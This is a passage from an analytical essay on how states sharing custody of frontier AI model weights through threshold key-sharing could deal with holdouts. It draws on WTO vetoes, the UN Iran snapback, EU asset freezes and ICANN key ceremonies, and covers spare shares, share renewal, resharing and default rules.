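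India thought other governments were the ones neglecting their commitments. A note from the Parliament of India says that after Bali the developed countries focused only on the customs agreement and ignored the rest of the package. India would have had much less to bargain with once that agreement became part of WTO rules, so it had a reason to withhold its consent even if it wanted only what Bali had promised. A founder in a 6-of-9 lock has the same reason to send its key share last.

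India then settled its differences with the United States. On 27 November 2014 the General Council adopted decisions on food stocks, the customs agreement and the remaining Bali work (Raja, *GC adopts decisions on TF, Food Security and post-Bali work program*, 2014). The decision on food stocks, *Public Stockholding for Food Security Purposes* (WTO, 2014), keeps the protection in place until members adopt a permanent solution, even if they miss the 2017 date. It also sets an earlier target of the end of 2015 and separates the subject from the wider farm talks.

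This is the clearest recent case of a WTO member consenting in exchange for a concession. The Philippine Mission to the WTO's *Philippine ambassador presides over crucial WTO meeting* attributes the impasse to a "political link" between the two decisions, and the General Council adopted both on the same day. But India got less than it demanded. It did not get a permanent solution, and the protection covers only stockholding programmes that already existed in December 2013.

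Members missed the 2015 target and still have no permanent solution. WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reports that the chair of the farm talks plans another session on food stocks for January 2027. India is under little pressure to settle, because its existing programmes stay protected and other members cannot adopt a replacement over its objection. The other members got their customs agreement about four months late.

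### A ban that nobody renewed

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films. This ban would expire unless members renewed it, unlike the protection for food stocks. It lapsed at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026.

The United States wanted to make the ban permanent, while Brazil wanted to extend it for only four years. Schumacher (2026), in *WTO talks end in stalemate over e-commerce*, reports that Brazil objected at the last minute to protest a separate dispute over agriculture. A US official described the split as "Brazil and Turkey vs 164 members", and Brazil accused the United States of "wanting the sky". The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, blamed neither and said both needed more time.

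Either Brazil or the United States could have been holding out. The American count points to Brazil, but Brazil was willing to accept four more years of the ban. If the United States preferred a four-year ban to none, it rejected an improvement in the hope of a bigger one. If Brazil had little objection to a longer ban and opposed it to get movement on agriculture, Brazil was holding out. Both could be true, as when two parties in Miettinen and Vanberg's model commit themselves to incompatible demands.

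Neither government had obtained what it wanted by late 2026. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the October meeting left the ban lapsed, and on 30 November Okonjo-Iweala said that substantive talks had not resumed in any area, including agriculture. The size of the loss is hard to judge because the lapse allows governments to charge duties but does not require them to, and a government that wants the revenue may count it as a gain.

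### One objection to an agreement among 131 members

The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement would make governments' investment rules more transparent and their procedures simpler. It would bind only its 131 participants, who make up 79% of the membership. They have asked 12 times since 2024 to add it to the rulebook, without success, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026).

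In Yaoundé, India was the only member to object to the investment facilitation agreement, after South Africa and Türkiye dropped their opposition. Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal criticise India's position in St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*. They point out that the agreement does not cover market access, investor protection or lawsuits by investors against states, and that India has already made similar reforms at home.

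India gave reasons of principle, saying that the agreement risked eroding the WTO's founding principles and the limits of its role, and that members should first agree on safeguards for plurilateral agreements in general. Its commerce ministry referred to "the systemic issue at hand", as quoted in Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). India also argues that investment is outside the WTO's mandate and that only "trade agreements" can enter the rulebook by this route.

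Several facts suggest that these are India's real reasons. India is not known to have asked for a payment, and it has kept objecting even though this has done some harm to its reputation. It presents itself as a defender of developing countries, yet 94 of the participants are developing economies. Its views also have more support than the small number of objectors suggests. In October 2026 the African, Caribbean and Pacific group insisted that plurilateral agreements stay within the WTO's mandate, although 40 of its 64 members have joined this one.

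But the principle also serves India's interests. Many governments turned to plurilateral agreements because talks among all members were deadlocked, those on agriculture for almost two decades. If they could bring such agreements into the WTO without India, they would have less need to offer it anything in those wider talks. A government would vote no whether it was defending the consensus rule or the value of its own veto. Likewise, a key-holder might refuse a harmless request so as not to set a precedent for ignoring its objections.

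India's next steps may help separate these motives. On 16 September 2026 it circulated principles for the safeguards it wants. If members adopt safeguards along those lines and India then accepts the agreement, its stated reason was probably the main one. Trade β Blog reports that experts disagree about whether India is softening or only trying to look more conciliatory. The principles do not specify the safeguards themselves, and India may insist on waiting for a complete package of WTO reforms.

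### Seven empty seats

The United States has refused for years to let members fill vacancies on the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, and all seven seats are empty. The WTO has not guaranteed a binding ruling with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019, according to the European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026). On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the selection of new judges begin, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

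The United States says it blocks appointments because the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. It says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, and argues that the body should not return to work while members are still discussing reform. The 132 members that want the seats filled reply that the discussions are no reason to leave them empty, because the treaty obliges members to fill them.

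The United States may believe its complaint, but it also gains from the vacancies on the Appellate Body. WTO rulings normally take effect almost automatically, but a government that loses a case can now hold up the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Kanth reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) that the United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. Kanth calls the appeal contradictory, which it is as a legal position, but it is also a sensible way to exploit the deadlock.

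That may help explain why nearly seven years have passed without a settlement. A holdout that gains nothing until it consents has a reason to settle eventually, but one that benefits from the deadlock can wait indefinitely unless the others offer it more than the deadlock is worth. The United States has also been slow to say what it would accept. The paper on dispute settlement that it circulated in July 2023 contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

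A key-holder could be in a similar position. If it has its own frontier model, keeping the shared one locked protects its lead. An offer of money or computing time might then have to be worth more than that lead, and the lead could be worth more than the requester would gain from unlocking the weights.

### Why the motive is hard to establish

Formal objections won a concession in 2014, left everyone without a deal on duties in 2026, and may have reflected conviction in the case of the investment agreement. Observers at the time had little beyond each government's own account to tell these cases apart. The United States saw India's 2014 demand as a breach of faith, while India saw it as enforcing a bargain.

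Success in one dispute may also make a government's later objections harder to believe. India obtained something for lifting a block in 2014, so other governments had grounds to suspect in 2026 that it was waiting for another offer. Making one would have encouraged the next block if they were right and achieved nothing if they were wrong. A requester facing a silent key-holder would know even less about the key-holder's motives.

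People who agree on why a member blocks Appellate Body appointments can still disagree about how much harm this does. Governments that value binding rulings see the empty body as a clear loss, while a government that thinks the judges exceeded their powers may see the vacancies as preventing further harm. Key-holders could disagree in the same way about how dangerous a locked model is.

### Going ahead without the objector

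Some groups of members have decided to proceed without consensus. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which is separate from the lapsed ban on duties, failed to win consensus in February 2025 and again in December. In Yaoundé its supporters announced they would go ahead with it under interim arrangements. There are now 67 supporters, 40% of the membership, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Okonjo-Iweala agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives governments' ratifications, and the supporters also want help from the WTO's staff.

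The dispute has since shifted from the agreement's substance to its use of the WTO. In July, Pakistan said it had no problem with the substance but objected to using WTO institutions without the members' consent. India asked what the legal basis was, and the United States said it was not a WTO agreement. Okonjo-Iweala replied that her role complied with international law and that no WTO rule prevented it. In October the United States again said she had no authority to take on the role, and the EU defended her. Naidu's analysis suggests that both sides have some valid arguments. Members can make any agreement outside the WTO, but it is unclear from the treaty whether WTO staff may serve such an agreement. Using the WTO's own dispute system would require everyone's consent.

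Other members have replaced the missing court of appeal with the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which participants send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators. It does not cover disputes with members that have not joined, including the United States. Members had found no comparable way to proceed with the investment agreement by October 2026, when Trade β Blog described it as still in suspension.

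These workarounds succeed, to the extent they do, because each participant controls its own laws and can accept arbitration without the objector's help. The participants can still cooperate if the objector denies them the WTO's name and services. States that share custody of model weights can't work around a holdout this way, because they can't use the weights without its key, though they could train another model together.

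### Attempts to change the rule

Several governments have proposed making it harder for a member to block a decision. Argentina's proposal would admit a plurilateral agreement once it had enough participants, and would require any objector to show in writing that a vital national interest was at stake. Switzerland has suggested that members promise not to block a decision that neither binds them nor affects their interests. Such a promise might not have stopped India from blocking the investment agreement, since India says the agreement would damage a system in which it has an interest.

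Naidu shows why the more ambitious proposals are unlikely to succeed. An amendment to the consensus rule, or to the rule for admitting plurilateral agreements, takes effect only when every member has accepted it. Members can reinterpret the treaty by a three-quarters majority, but not to get around the amendment procedure. A government that wants to keep its veto can therefore use it to block changes to the rule, as with the EU's clauses for switching to majority voting. Softer changes, such as an understanding that objectors should give reasons, need no amendment but would leave the veto in place.

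The talks were active in late 2026 but not close to a result. On 23 October members were still discussing how to organise them, according to WTO (2026). Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) judged that members were continuing the discussion until politics allowed real progress. Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, who had led the reform talks before Yaoundé, said he was "not really" optimistic (Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026)). Members planned to review progress again on 9 December and hoped to have something to adopt at their next ministerial conference, in 2028.

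## Surplus shares and replacement of a key-holder

Unlike WTO members, the designers of a shared key can limit vetoes before anyone holds one, by issuing more shares than the quorum needs. The requester can then leave out any holder that asks too much.

Competition between willing founders then pushes what they can get for a share down towards the least they would accept for consenting. Miettinen and Vanberg cite some evidence that people bargain this way, a 2018 experiment by Miller, Montero and Vanberg in which bargainers tended to leave out the "expensive" players.

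This works only if the founders act separately, and states that deal with the same requester every month may learn not to undercut one another.

### Whether one spare is enough

In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, a single spare party prevents delay, but that party is always available, and governments are less dependable. Suppose a project keeps the quorum at six and issues seven shares, and each holder is independently available 90% of the time. A holder counts as unavailable if it has lost its share or objects on principle, but not if it is bargaining.

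The spare share prevents holdouts only when all seven key-holders are available, which is the case for 48% of requests. For another 37%, exactly one holder is missing and the remaining six are all pivotal. For the other 15%, there is no quorum. To have the spare in 95% of requests, the project would need each holder to be available 99.3% of the time, which is difficult for governments that hold elections, reshuffle ministries and have disputes with each other.

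### How many spares to issue

A project can size the surplus from two estimates: the number of holders likely to be absent (a) and the size of the largest group likely to refuse together (b). It then needs one more share, because a surplus of a + b only just reaches the quorum and leaves everyone in it pivotal:

n = m + a + b + 1

Suppose three allied founders refuse as a bloc and each other holder is absent 10% of the time. With about one absence expected, a quorum of six requires 6 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 11 shares. The table shows how different numbers of shares would perform during the refusal.

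| Shares issued, quorum of six | Chance that at least six holders are available | Chance that at least seven are |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53% | 0% |
| 10 | 85% | 48% |
| 11 | 96% | 81% |
| 12 | 99% | 95% |

The nine-share lock has three spare shares, but the bloc can use up all of them by withholding its own. Even with 11 shares, two or more of the eight holders outside the bloc are absent for nearly one request in five, which leaves no spare. A project that wants to avoid this should plan for a bad month, like ICANN's in April 2020, rather than an average one.

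The size of the likely bloc is harder to estimate and depends partly on what the lock is for. A surplus of shares large enough to bypass four founders that want money will also bypass four that have found a real danger. Miettinen and Vanberg describe an older version of this trade-off, from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in which requiring more consents makes a decision less likely to harm someone who opposed it but makes any decision harder to reach. No formula can settle how many objectors should be able to stop an unlocking.

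### What the spares cost in security

Every extra share is also another share to steal. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance of obtaining any given share and each holder has a 10% chance of refusing, all independently. These rates are only illustrative. The chance that the thieves get at least m of n shares is:

P(theft) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n

Nine shares can form 84 different groups of six, and twelve can form 924, which is largely why the risk of theft rises about tenfold in the first four rows below. The same formula gives the chance that too many holders refuse, with 10% in place of 5% and the sum starting at n − m + 1 refusals.

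| Lock | Chance that thieves obtain a quorum | Chance that the quorum fails | Holders needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-of-9 | 1.2 in a million | 0.8% | 4 |
| 6-of-10 | 2.8 in a million | 0.16% | 5 |
| 6-of-11 | 5.8 in a million | 0.03% | 6 |
| 6-of-12 | 11 in a million | 0.005% | 7 |
| 7-of-12 | 0.5 in a million | 0.05% | 6 |
| 8-of-12 | 0.02 in a million | 0.4% | 5 |
| 9-of-12 | 0.0004 in a million | 2.6% | 4 |

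Adding three shares to a 6-of-9 lock while keeping the quorum at six makes failure about 170 times less likely but theft about ten times more likely. Raising the quorum to seven, for a 7-of-12 lock, reduces both risks compared with 6-of-9, theft to less than half and failure to about a fifteenth. Keeping the two-thirds rule, which gives 8-of-12, also reduces both, though the risk of failure only halves.

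Raising the quorum by one for every new share is a mistake if the aim is to limit holdouts. The 9-of-12 lock can open with three shares missing, just as 6-of-9 can, but it has more holders whose shares might be missing, so it fails about three times as often.

Another defect of a 6-of-12 lock is that two rival groups of six could each unlock the weights without the other. With a quorum of six, 11 is the largest number of shares that prevents this. Shamir also recommended this number for robustness, using n = 2m − 1, where n is the number of shares and m is the quorum. Five of the 11 shares can be lost without losing the key, and a thief who steals five of the remaining six still learns nothing about it.

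The weakest assumption behind these figures is that thefts are independent. If all the holders kept their shares in the same make of vault, and a single flaw had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing them all, the risk of theft would be about 1,000 in a million with either nine shares or twelve. Buying different equipment for different holders would then reduce the risk far more than cutting the number of shares.

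### Who should hold the spares

A project that adds three shares to the 6-of-9 lock could give them to three more states, to a state that already has one, or to a neutral body, and this choice determines who gains power. The next table keeps the quorum at six. It again assumes a 5% chance that thieves break into a given holder's vault, and that they take everything in it if they do.

| Holder of the three extra shares | Chance that thieves obtain a quorum | Spare shares left if the United States refuses | Other holders the United States needs |
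|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (6-of-9) | 1.2 in a million | 2 | 5 |
| Three new states | 11 in a million | 5 | 5 |
| The United States | 2,900 in a million | 2 | 2 |
| One neutral body | 420 in a million | 5 | 3 |

Adding more key-holding states gives the widest protection against any single refusal, but it also dilutes the existing founders' power to object, and whoever picks the new members gains most. If the United States brought in three close allies, it would need only two of the original eight partners. Under the Forethought plan, later members can buy equity but only founders receive parts of the key, so later members are obvious candidates to become extra key-holders. They might ask for something in return for joining on those terms.

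Giving several shares to one state is technically simple. Shamir proposed it for companies, with three shares for the president, two for each vice-president and one for each executive. If signing a cheque takes any three shares, the president can sign alone. Among states, the extra shares would give their holder more power. With four shares, the United States would need two partners instead of five, which would defeat the lock's purpose, to guard against US defection.

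Extra shares also protect only against refusal by other states, because a state that refuses withholds all of its own. If the United States refuses in the ordinary 6-of-9 lock, eight shares remain, two more than the quorum. Eight also remain if it refuses while holding four of twelve. Extra shares could even create a new veto, since a state that holds more than n − m shares can block alone. If the project raised the quorum to nine because there were now twelve shares, the United States could keep the weights locked by itself.

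Giving every founder a second share and doubling the quorum changes nothing, because unlocking still takes six founders.

A neutral body, such as an international secretariat, could stand in for absent holders without favouring any state. *Secret sharing scheme based on hashing* (2023) offers a rough model, in which a central dealer keeps extra "controlling" shares. Revoking a participant's share lowers the threshold by one, so the dealer can replace the revoked share with a controlling one. This is convenient but requires trusting the dealer.

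A secretariat with three shares in a 6-of-12 lock would decide the outcome whenever three, four or five founders were willing, and founders might not trust it with that much power. It would probably not ask for money, but the state that hosts it could put pressure on its staff. Giving one share each to three separate bodies in different countries would reduce that danger and bring the risk of theft back to 11 in a million. The treaty could also let these bodies use their shares only in certain cases, such as to replace a lost share or after a deadline has passed.

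ICANN designed its secure sites so that its staff could hold a key signing ceremony alone in a disaster, according to its *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020). In 2020, four outside representatives passed their credentials to staff members, although a normal ceremony needs only three (Kühne, 2020). For a time, ICANN held enough credentials to act by itself. It warned in the plan that this might dilute trust, and offered an outside auditor, a live stream and published footage to compensate. The arrangement worked because the representatives were willing to hand over their credentials, which a state holding out for payment would not do.

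### Renewing shares against slow theft

The 5% in the theft calculations does not account for how long the shares must stay secure. A lock on model weights may have to last for years, and thieves who break into one vault a year can eventually collect six shares.

The usual remedy comes from Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995), in *Proactive Secret Sharing*. At regular intervals, the holders replace all their shares with new ones for the same key, without ever rebuilding it. In the 2-of-3 example with a key of 7, A, B and C held the values 11, 15 and 19 on the line y = 7 + 4x. A renewal goes like this:

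1. Each holder secretly picks a random line through zero and sends every other holder its point on that line. Suppose the three lines add up to y = 5x, though no single holder knows this.
2. Each holder adds up the points it has received, including its own, and adds the total to its share. A adds 5, B adds 10 and C adds 15, which gives 16, 25 and 34.
3. Each holder erases its old share.

The new values lie on y = 7 + 9x, so the key is still 7. A thief who stole A's old 11 last year and steals B's new 25 this year would calculate a key of −3. A thief must therefore steal two shares between one renewal and the next. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) still uses essentially this method for the shares of a key that signs digital documents.

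Renewing shares regularly makes it much harder for thieves to collect a quorum. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of breaking into each holder of a 6-of-9 lock. After five years without renewal, they have a 23% chance of having any given share and a 0.6% chance of having a quorum. With yearly renewal, their chance of getting a quorum over the same period is about 6 in a million, provided that each renewal also shuts out the thieves who got in. A 6-of-12 lock renewed every year is roughly a hundred times safer than a 6-of-9 lock that is never renewed. A project worried about the security risk of spare shares would therefore do better to renew often than to give up the spares.

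The same paper shows how the other holders can rebuild a lost share for its owner without learning it themselves, so an accidental loss reduces the surplus only until the next repair. Repair requires a quorum of honest holders. Herzberg and colleagues allow for up to m − 1 dishonest or broken holders, and therefore require that such holders make up less than half of the total. For a quorum of m = 6, that again means at least 11 shares. In a 6-of-9 lock, five bad holders would leave only four good ones, too few to repair a share.

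*Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing* (Schultz, 2007) assumes a network on which messages can be delayed indefinitely, so nobody can tell a slow holder from a faulty one. Its method needs at least 3t + 1 holders to tolerate t faulty ones, or 16 for a quorum of six. Governments can agree on a date for the renewal and treat anyone who misses it as absent, so the more relevant number is probably 11, though they would still sometimes count a slow ally as hostile.

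### Moving the key to a new group

Renewal keeps the same holders, so replacing one requires resharing, in which existing holders issue new shares to a different group. Each participating holder divides its own share among the new holders, and each new holder combines the pieces it receives to form its own. Schultz traces the method to Desmedt and Jajodia's work in 1997.

Suppose A and B want to replace C with D, starting from the original values of 11 and 15. The key is twice A's value minus B's:

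2 × 11 − 15 = 7

A hides its part, 22, in a new random line, say y = 22 + 3x. B hides its part, −15, in another, say y = −15 + 2x. Each gives A, B and D the values of its line at x = 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each holder then adds its two numbers, which gives A 12, B 17 and D 22. These points lie on y = 7 + 5x, so any two holders can recover the key, 7, and nobody has seen it during the process.

A holder could sabotage resharing by substituting another number for its true part. The new shares would be consistent with each other but produce the wrong key, and if the old shares were gone, the weights would be permanently unreadable. The resharing method in *Pivot* (2026), designed for a group of servers, therefore requires each old holder to prove that its contribution matches the share it held. A custody project would need a similar check before anyone destroyed an old share.

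### Why replacement has to come early

A and B could replace C without its consent, but only if they both agreed, because resharing the key took two shares, as unlocking the weights did. In larger schemes, too, any group that can reshare the key without a particular founder could also unlock the weights without it, so resharing can remove a troublesome founder only while it is not yet pivotal.

Suppose two founders of a 6-of-9 project have dropped out, and the remaining members know that a third is preparing demands, though it still cooperates in public. The other six can reshare the key to a new group that excludes this third founder. If one of the six loses its share before they do this, the remaining five need a share from the founder they wanted to remove, and it can refuse to help with the resharing just as it can refuse to unlock the weights.

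The project should therefore replace holders when the first one drops out, while replacement still seems unnecessary. Governments may be tempted to wait, because finding a new state is awkward and the lock still works. A crisis can also interrupt the process. IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies, had planned to replace two representatives in April 2020 (IANA 2020). Kühne reports that it postponed this when the pandemic forced it to cut the ceremony down to essentials. The delay did no harm because the representatives still in post cooperated.

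Replacement is also incomplete until enough old shares are destroyed. C is out of the new group but still has its old value of 19, and if A has kept its old 11, the two can recover the key. For a 6-of-9 lock, the old shares stop working only when at least four of the nine holders have destroyed theirs, and the expelled founder has no reason to do so. Shamir noted that a departing executive's share is deleted only when the executive makes it inaccessible "even to himself", and no inspector can prove that a government has no copy left. Encrypting the weights again with a new key would not solve this, because anyone who had kept the old encrypted file could still open it with the old shares.

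Resharing can also be used to exclude founders with honest objections. Six founders of a 6-of-9 project could reshare the key among themselves and, since the method allows a new threshold, lower the quorum to four. The six could already unlock the weights together, but after resharing any four of them could do so, and the three excluded founders could no longer help block it. A treaty could forbid this, but as with the vote, the encryption would not enforce the treaty. If each founder named its own successor in advance, an absent founder's share would not go to another founder's ally, which might reduce some of the suspicion.

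## Deadlines and default rules

A project with no spare shares left can't bypass a founder that is holding out, but it can limit how long the founder has to bargain. It can set a deadline and, much more importantly, a default rule that applies if the deadline passes without a decision.

### Why talks run to the last minute

People who bargain against a deadline tend to agree shortly before it. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. It also cites experiments by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) in which changing the bargaining conditions affected what people agreed on much more than it affected their tendency to agree late.

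In their main experiment, Gneezy and his co-authors had 96 people, mostly students, bargain in pairs over 25 tokens worth five cents each. One player made offers. If the other rejected an offer, the first had to either raise it by at least one token or end the game, leaving both with nothing. In theory, this favours the player who rejects, because that player can keep refusing until the offer reaches 24. With a deadline, theory instead favours the player making the offers, who can wait until the last second and then offer a single token.

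| Time limit | Average accepted offer, out of 25 tokens | Games that ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 13% |
| Three minutes | 11.5 | 20% |
| One minute | 10.5 | 22% |

The deadline helped the player who could make the last offer, but by far less than the theory predicts, and more games ended with nothing for anyone. In another version, the player making offers could turn to a second partner after failing with the first. The average accepted offer then fell to 10.6 tokens without a deadline and 8.5 with a three-minute deadline, so a second partner and a deadline together lowered accepted offers more than either did alone.

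A requester at zero slack has no second partner, and it can't be sure of making the last offer because a founder could also save its final demand for the last hour. The deadline may even raise the price if missing it hurts the requester more than the founder. Suppose that unlocking is worth $10 billion to the requester, which has also promised a service to hospitals by the deadline and will owe them $2 billion if it fails. If time runs out, the requester loses $2 billion and the founder loses nothing. Compared with missing the deadline, a deal is worth $12 billion, and an even split gives the founder $6 billion instead of the $5 billion it would get without the penalty.

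*Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) attributes late agreements to optimism. If each side expects its position to improve, neither settles until just before the deadline, when one of them is about to be proved wrong. Simsek and Yildiz also find that optimism before an election has a similar effect, so a requester that hopes for a friendlier government in a partner country might wait for the vote before making a serious offer.

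A deadline can also pass without an agreement. In a declaration on patents and public health, WTO members set themselves a deadline of December 2002, which they missed because a single member prevented consensus (Miettinen and Vanberg 2023, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*). India likewise blocked consensus on the customs agreement, and the July 2014 deadline passed. In both cases, the objector still had its veto after the deadline.

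### The outcome without a decision

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much power the default creates. In their model, a school board that wants the largest possible budget puts one figure to a vote. If voters reject it, the budget reverts to an amount already fixed by law.

A voter who thinks $5 million is the right school budget, and who dislikes overspending and underspending equally, will accept anything up to $10 million if the fallback is zero, because the alternative is having no school. If the fallback is $4 million, the limit is $6 million. If the fallback is $5 million or more, the board can't get this voter to approve any increase. The worse the outcome without a decision, the more the board can extract. Voters can therefore be better off when the board is allowed to levy some tax without asking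 them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly perverse.

A later rule change in Oregon provided a test. Before 1987, the fallback for many school districts was zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this safety net sharply limited school boards' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

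When five founders in a 6-of-9 lock have agreed and three can't be reached, the last founder has the same kind of power as the school board. Suppose again that unlocking is worth $10 billion to the requester and would cost this founder $1 billion, perhaps because the model would compete with one of its industries.

If the weights stay locked unless six founders approve, both sides get nothing without a deal. A deal produces a joint gain of $9 billion. To split it evenly, the requester pays the founder $5.5 billion, of which $1 billion covers the founder's cost and $4.5 billion is rent.

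If the weights instead open unless four founders object, the last founder's objection is not enough to keep them locked, and the requester gets its $10 billion without a deal. To keep the weights locked, the founder would have to offer the requester more than $10 billion, which is not worth doing to avoid a loss of $1 billion, so the weights open and nobody pays.

The second rule looks much worse if unlocking the weights would cost the founder $12 billion. Under the first rule, no price the requester would pay could cover that loss, so the weights stay locked, as they should. Under the second, the founder has to pay the requester between $10 billion and $12 billion to keep them locked. If it can't raise the money, the weights open and the two together are $2 billion worse off.

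The founder's position changes because of both the default and the number of objections required. If one objection were enough to keep the weights closed, a founder that wanted payment would simply object. WTO members treat silence as consent, but a single objection still blocks a decision.

A default can also take effect after a delay. Suppose the requester loses 1% of the remaining value for each week it waits, the founder loses nothing by consenting, and the weights unlock automatically after a fixed time. A deal then saves the requester only the value it would lose by waiting, so that is all the two sides can divide.

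| Weights open by default after | Value the requester loses by waiting | Payment to the last founder with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4% | $0.2 billion |
| 90 days | 12% | $0.6 billion |
| One year | 41% | $2 billion |
| Never | All of it | $5 billion |

The payment also shrinks as the deadline approaches. Sixty days into a 90-day wait, the founder can expect only about $0.2 billion. A founder that wants money should therefore settle early, although it would gain by settling last if there were no default rule.

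### Rulings, sanctions and frozen assets

Governments have reversed defaults in this way to get round vetoes. Under the WTO's predecessor, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding of 1994 reversed this default. Under Article 16.4, members adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or every member present, including the winner, agrees not to adopt it.

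After this change, a losing government could no longer block a ruling by refusing consent. But the change did not cover the appointment of appeal judges, which still required consensus, so the United States could give losing governments their veto back by keeping the court of appeal empty.

The UN Security Council used a similar device against Iran. In 2015 it endorsed an agreement that lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to do so. UN News (2025) explains the solution in Resolution 2231, known as the snapback. If a participant in the agreement reports a significant breach, the council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically,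 so Russia or China could not use a veto to prevent their return.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback in August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on 19 September four members supported continued relief, nine opposed it and two abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one failed without a veto. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which also failed, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

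The snapback had given the Europeans leverage. The British representative told the council that her country had offered Iran an extension if it resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Iran had not met these conditions. The bad default made refusal worse for Iran but did not produce a settlement, which is a reason for caution about the precise figures that bargaining models give.

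The parties then disputed whether the Europeans had been entitled to start the countdown. Russia argued that they had no legal or procedural grounds and had themselves violated the agreement. The United Kingdom replied that a participant only had to notify the council of what it believed to be a significant breach. A key-release system with a similar trigger would invite the same argument, and its designers would have to decide in advance who could settle it.

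A year later, Russia and China could still veto the monitoring of the sanctions. They opposed reviving the committee that oversees the sanctions, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a US proposal to renew the mandate of the committee's expert panel, which was due to expire on 26 September. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) gives the vote as 11 in favour, with two abstentions. Russia maintained that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that the council's work on the matter was over. The sanctions themselves remain in force, according to i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (2026), because the snapback had restored them automatically, whereas renewing the experts' mandate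 required an ordinary resolution.

In December 2025, the European Union reversed the default for its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets, so that the freeze continues unless the EU lifts it. Before then, the sanctions behind the freeze expired unless all 27 governments renewed them every six months, so any one government could have ended the freeze by refusing. If each renewal had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in three years, or six renewals, would be about 26%.

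*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) forbids any transfer of these assets and sets no end date. The ban ends once Russia has stopped its war, has provided enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without harm to the EU's economy, and has ceased actions that pose a serious risk to that economy. The Commission must review the ban by the end of 2026 and every year after. If a review ends without agreement, the ban stays in place. The Council can wind it down only by amending the regulation on a proposal from the Commission, so a single government can't end the ban.

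The governments could make this change without unanimity because they treated the freeze as an emergency economic measure under Article 122 of the EU treaty. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that the assets would stay frozen even if the sanctions lapsed. The rest of the sanctions still need unanimous renewal.

Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze remains mainly a matter of foreign policy and that the EU exceeded its powers. It adds that this could weaken the security for the €90 billion loan to Ukraine, which the frozen assets partly back. The Russian central bank sued on 27 February 2026, in a case that Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) lists as T-150/26. Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026) reports the bank's complaint that the regulation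 blocks its assets indefinitely and denies it judicial protection. The regulation does bar the enforcement of court decisions that Russia obtains against the freeze, although it preserves a limited right to judicial review. If the court annulled the regulation, the freeze would again need unanimous renewal every six months.

### Silence as refusal

The EU and the WTO can both let a decision pass when a member says nothing, because a person counts the votes under rules that specify how to treat silence. Decrypting the weights requires six key shares, however the rules treat silence. A treaty could declare that a founder consents if it hasn't replied within 60 days, and a court might find the founder in breach, but the project would still have only five shares.

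A default written into the treaty works only if the states also build a mechanism that can supply the missing share. This creates a security problem that voting rules don't have, because someone could corrupt the mechanism, steal it or give it a false date to obtain the share before the deadline. Every technical default gives up some protection against theft or seizure to reduce exposure to holdouts, and the designs differ mainly in who could abuse them.

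### A quorum that falls with time

Some Bitcoin wallets have a quorum that falls after a delay. A typical example needs all three owners to sign at first, but only two after about 90 days. The rule attached to the coins requires any three of four conditions: the three owners' signatures and the passing of 12,960 blocks, the batches in which the network records payments about every ten minutes. The delay can therefore replace one signature. Moving the coins restarts the count.

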